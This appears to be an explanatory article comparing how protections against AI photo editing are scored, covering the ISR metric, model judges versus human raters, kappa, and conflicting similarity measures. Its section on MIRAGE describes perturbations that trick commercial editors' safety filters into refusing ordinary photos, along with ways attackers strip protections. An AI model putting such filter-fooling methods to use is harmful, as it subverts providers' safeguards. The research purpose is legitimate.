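An evaluator could use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, without needing a reference image, but Dong and colleagues found a case where CLIP failed too. They used it to score a photograph and a correctly edited version against a detailed description of the intended result, which included a crown. The unedited photograph scored higher, even though it had no crown. They suggest that CLIP may respond more to the overall match between picture and text than to the one detail the edit was supposed to change.

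### The immunization success rate

Dong and colleagues instead ask whether the attacker could use the result. A protection succeeds if the edited image misses the instruction, or if it is too degraded to be of use to the attacker. The immunization success rate (ISR) is the share of edits that meet at least one of these conditions:

ISR = number of successful protections / number of edits tested

The judges are two multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Dong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The protection counts as successful only if both judges independently conclude that it worked. The invented verdicts below show how this works when the instruction is to add a crown.

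| Output | Judge A | Judge B | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crown | Misses the instruction | Misses the instruction | Succeeds |
| Clear crown | No fault | No fault | Fails |
| Blotchy shape on the head | Misses the instruction | Too degraded | Succeeds |
| Crown with some noise | Too degraded | No fault | Fails |

In the third row, the judges reach the same verdict for different reasons. Judge A sees no crown, while judge B sees a crown in a ruined picture. The edit still counts as a confirmed success, even though each judge has rejected the other's reason.

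Dong and colleagues describe ISR as a lower bound because one lenient judge can't produce a success on its own. This safeguard works best if the judges make different mistakes, and two Gemini models may make some of the same ones.

### Results on three editors

Dong and colleagues tested 100 images: 35 portraits, 35 landscapes and 30 artworks. They optimised each perturbation for one instruction, then tested it with that instruction and five new ones. Their own protection, SIFM, targets the two conditions in ISR. It pushes the editor's internal features away from those of the unprotected edit, so that the output doesn't follow the instruction, and shrinks the features to degrade the picture. The best competing method differs from cell to cell in the table.

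| Editor | SIFM, original instruction | Best rival, original | SIFM, new instructions | Best rival, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 79% | 70% | 65% | 54% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 83% | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| HQ-Edit | 97% | 92% | 71% | 69% |

Some of the failed edits were spectacular. Asked to make a woman look like a zombie, HQ-Edit returned a picture of a hallway.

The lower scores on new instructions suggest that the perturbations are partly specific to the instruction used to make them, but that can't explain the whole drop. One of the rivals, the encoder version of PhotoGuard, doesn't use an instruction; it only pushes the image's latent code towards an uninformative target. Its ISR still fell from 63% to 54% on Stable Diffusion 3, from 75% to 51% on InstructPix2Pix and from 84% to 62% on HQ-Edit. The editors may have carried out the new instructions more reliably.

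To show that LPIPS can mislead, Dong and colleagues compare two other protections, MIST and ACE, on InstructPix2Pix. MIST changed the edits more as measured by LPIPS (0.4420 compared with 0.4258) but had a lower ISR (64% compared with 68%). The ISR difference is four edits out of 100, which could easily be chance. Their results for HQ-Edit with new instructions are stronger evidence. The protections SA and SDS both had a PSNR of 8.90, and SA had a slightly higher LPIPS, but SA's ISR was 52% and SDS's was 69%, a difference of 85 edits out of 500.

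### Do the judges agree with people?

Dong and colleagues asked three people to judge 150 of the edits by the same two conditions, then calculated how often pairs of judges agreed.

| Pair of judges | Misses the instruction | Too degraded | Protection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | 79% | 76% |
| The two models | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| A person and a model | 73% | 72% | 74% |

They conclude that ISR is a reliable substitute for human judgement, because people agreed with the models on the final verdict almost as often as with each other. The gap is much wider for the first condition, whether the edit misses the instruction, which is what distance scores can't measure. On that condition, people agreed with each other 84% of the time and with the models 73% of the time.

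Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If 70% of edits are successes and two judges hand out their verdicts at random in that proportion, they both say "success" in 49% of cases and both say "failure" in 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Dong and colleagues don't report kappa or the share of successes among the 150 edits, so the table below shows the values for three possible shares.

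| Share of successes | Chance agreement | κ, two people (76%) | κ, person and model (74%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

A share of 70% puts the judges only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The low figure for pairs of people suggests that the question itself is hard.

The two models disagreed on 26% of the edits. Every disagreement counts as a failure, so ISR on these edits would be 13 points lower than the average of the two models' separate success rates. Requiring agreement therefore shifts the score by more than SIFM's nine-point lead on Stable Diffusion 3, although it would shift the other methods' scores too.

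In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) checked more thoroughly. VETO protects a photograph by making the editor's attention, the mechanism by which it looks up details in the source photograph, less selective. They measured the edit success rate, for which, unlike ISR, lower means better protection. An edit counted as successful only if it followed the instruction, left everything else unchanged, kept the subject's identity and had no major visual defects.

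Five people each judged the same 300 outputs, and pairs of them agreed on 82.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdicts matched the majority's on 87.0% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.60, while those of the open model Qwen3-VL matched on 71.9%, with a kappa of 0.37. When Grebe and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL separately for each kind of failure instead of for one overall verdict, its agreement with the majority fell to 56.5%.

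Their results also show that raw agreement can be uninformative. On images protected by VETO and edited with FLUX.2, Gemini agreed with the majority on 96.7% of outputs, but kappa was 0. Nearly all those edits had failed, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed just as often. On unprotected images edited with FIBO-Edit, where the outcome was less predictable, two people agreed only 63.3% of the time.

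In a larger study, ten people judged 9,000 outputs, one person per output, without knowing which protection they were looking at. The table shows edit success rates for FIBO-Edit on 150 instructions that changed something within the existing scene. Each protection has its own perturbation budget.

| Protection | Successful edits, according to people | Successful edits, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
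| None | 86.0% | 67.3% |
| PhotoGuard | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| EditShield | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| DeContext | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| VETO | 12.7% | 5.3% |

Gemini judged edit success more strictly than people did, which made every protection look stronger. EditShield reduced edit success relative to unprotected images by 84% when Gemini was the judge and by 56% when people were. Gemini and people agreed more closely on the ranking of protections than on the size of the reductions, although DeContext and VETO tied only under Gemini's judgments.

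### Edits that fail without protection

Dong and colleagues don't report an ISR for unprotected images. Editing models sometimes produce bad pictures or fail to follow instructions even without any interference, and ISR counts those failures as successful protection.

Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, tested two recent editors with Qwen3-VL as the judge and found that between 18% and 20% of edits failed on unprotected images. With FLUX.1 Kontext and a set of full-body photographs, the edit success rate was 81.6% without protection and 81.8% with PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard did not reduce the success rate, but a score that counts every failed edit as a successful defense would give it 18%. The judge also required the edit to preserve identity and unrelated content, so the failure rate under ISR's two conditions might be different.

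A simple correction is possible. Let p be the share of edits that fail with protection and u the share that fail without it. If every edit that fails without protection would also fail with it, the share of otherwise successful edits that the protection stopped is:

(p − u) / (1 − u)

The correction affects weak protections much more than strong ones. If u were 20%, SIFM's 79% on Stable Diffusion 3 would fall to 74%, and EditShield's 26% on the same editor with new instructions would fall to about 8%.

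The failure rate for edits of unprotected images can also vary greatly. In Grebe and colleagues' benchmark, with Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2 failed 17% of the time when placing the subject of an unprotected image in a new scene, and FIBO-Edit failed 51% of the time. Grebe and colleagues therefore divide the editor's success rate on protected images by its rate on unprotected ones. An even cleaner test would use only photographs and instructions for which the unprotected edit had succeeded.

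### Different judges and different scores

Gu and colleagues used ISR to evaluate a newer protection, SPIN, but replaced the two Gemini judges with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They retested several protections from Dong and colleagues' paper, including SIFM. The table compares the two sets of results for InstructPix2Pix.

| Protection | Original instruction, Dong | Original instruction, Gu | New instructions, Dong | New instructions, Gu |
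|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 75% | 83% | 51% | 82% |
| EditShield | 48% | 77% | 36% | 79% |
| MIST | 64% | 86% | 42% | 83% |
| SIFM | 83% | 91% | 68% | 85% |

EditShield's score on new instructions more than doubled. The increase can't be attributed entirely to the judges, because Gu and colleagues also used 500 different images, different instructions and 20 optimisation steps instead of 100. But comparing SPIN's 91% from one paper with SIFM's 68% from the other would suggest a lead of 23 points, when the lead in a direct comparison was 6.

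Gu and colleagues publish the instructions they gave the judges, who had to answer yes or no on each condition without explanation. They also told the judges that the edited picture came from a protected image, which could lead the judges to expect a failure. The researchers could test this by leaving that detail out and checking whether the verdicts change.

Their results are another reason to score unprotected images. On Stable Diffusion 3 with new instructions, edits of images protected by EditShield had a PSNR of 20.64 against edits of the clean images, about the same as the 20.78 for random noise with the original instructions. EditShield's ISR was still 50%. Either small changes can ruin half the edits, or many of the edits would have failed anyway.

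In this comparison, distance scores track successful protection better than Dong and colleagues' argument might suggest. Gu and colleagues report legible PSNR and ISR figures for nine protections on Stable Diffusion 3 with the original instructions, and the two measures rank these protections in nearly the same order. The clear exception is MIST, which changed the edits the third most but had the lowest ISR, at 56%. A large average distance therefore often goes with successful protection, but it can't establish success in a particular case.

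In both papers, the authors' own protection ranks first, and the papers share three authors, so SPIN isn't an independent test of ISR. Using models as judges doesn't remove this problem, because the authors still choose the images, the editing instructions, the wording of the judges' task and the rival methods' settings. Grebe and colleagues also evaluated their own protection, VETO, but their human raters had no part in developing it, and a rival, DeContext, sometimes won. For example, on the AnyEdit benchmark with FIBO-Edit, people accepted 17.3% of edits with DeContext and 22.0% with VETO.

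### A ruined picture, a different person or no change

The owner of a photograph might be satisfied if an attempted AI edit produced a ruined picture, a convincing picture of somebody else, or the original photograph unchanged. The available scores treat these outcomes differently.

DeContext reduces how much the editor attends to the source photograph. The editor may then follow the instruction but generate a different person. That picture would be useless for spreading lies about a particular woman, but it would satisfy someone who just wanted a picture of a woman in a nightclub. Grebe and colleagues and Abdel Magid and colleagues count the loss of identity as a failed edit. ISR has no separate condition for identity, so the result depends on whether the judge interprets the instruction as implying that the person should stay the same.

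The scores can even lead to opposite conclusions. On a set of portraits edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, DeContext reduced the edit success rate from 82% to 21%. But PickScore, which measures how well a picture matches a caption of the intended result, rose from 21.05 to 21.84, so by that measure the protection improved the edits. The scores disagree because the edited pictures fitted the caption but no longer showed the same face. Face similarity, measured with the face-recognition model ArcFace, fell from 0.91 to 0.35.

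Abdel Magid and colleagues' own protection does the opposite of DeContext by making the editor rely so heavily on the source photograph that it copies the photograph instead of editing it. On the full-body photographs, this reduced edit success from 81.6% to 5.1%. But they treat lower ArcFace similarity as a sign of stronger protection. A perfect copy, the ideal result of their method, would have the highest possible similarity and therefore the worst score on that measure.

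The benchmark *PREEMPT* (2026) also counts low similarity as good protection. It does include unprotected images, whose average semantic similarity after editing was 0.729, compared with 0.270 for the strongest protection in one test. The benchmark appears to measure similarity to the original photograph, since an unprotected image scores exactly 1 before editing. If so, a protection that made the editor return the photograph unchanged would score worse than no protection.

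*NullEdit* (2026) aims for the editing model to return the photograph unchanged. Ten people rated its outputs and those of rival methods on how well they suppressed the edit, preserved the source and resembled no edit. NullEdit ranked first in 73.7%, 76.2% and 73.5% of trials respectively. In a separate test, giving less weight to preserving the photograph suppressed edits more strongly, but a face detector then found no face in 93.5% to 99% of the outputs. *NullEdit* treats this result as a collapse, although it would count as success under ISR.

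The right outcome also depends on the harm the owner fears. In *BODYBENCH*, Li, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had tested these protections against nudification, the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, although it is one of the best-documented harms of image generators. They built a benchmark from 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults and found that PSNR was essentially uncorrelated with protection against such edits. A fake nude with a slightly different background or some visible noise could do as much damage as a clean one.

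### Refusal as a yes-or-no outcome

If an attack makes a commercial editor refuse a request, no judge is needed to decide whether it succeeded, because a refusal is as definite as a wrong label from a classifier. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a perturbation that makes the editor's safety filter classify an ordinary photograph as forbidden content, such as sexually explicit imagery, so the editor refuses the request whatever the instruction.

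Nasery and colleagues tested MIRAGE on editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI and report success rates above 88% on all three, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Older protections had little effect on these editors, but the comparison uses two definitions of success. MIRAGE was counted as successful when the editor refused the request. The older protections are meant to spoil the edited picture rather than prevent it, so for most of them a Gemini model judged whether the edit had failed.

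A refusal is easy to count, but it depends on a filter that the provider can change without notice. Nasery and colleagues saw the results for xAI's Grok fluctuate considerably within a few weeks and reran all their experiments on June 10, 2026. An attacker can also edit the photograph on their own computer with a model that has no filter.

Attackers can also try to remove the perturbation. When Nasery and colleagues used public image models to push a protected photograph away from the forbidden concepts, refusals by Google's and xAI's editors dropped to 12.5%. Ordinary handling of an image can also weaken protection. Grebe and colleagues trained a version of VETO to withstand common image processing. It reduced edit success to 3% of the unprotected rate when the editor received the protected file directly, but only to 55% after JPEG compression and resizing, which roughly imitate social media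 processing.
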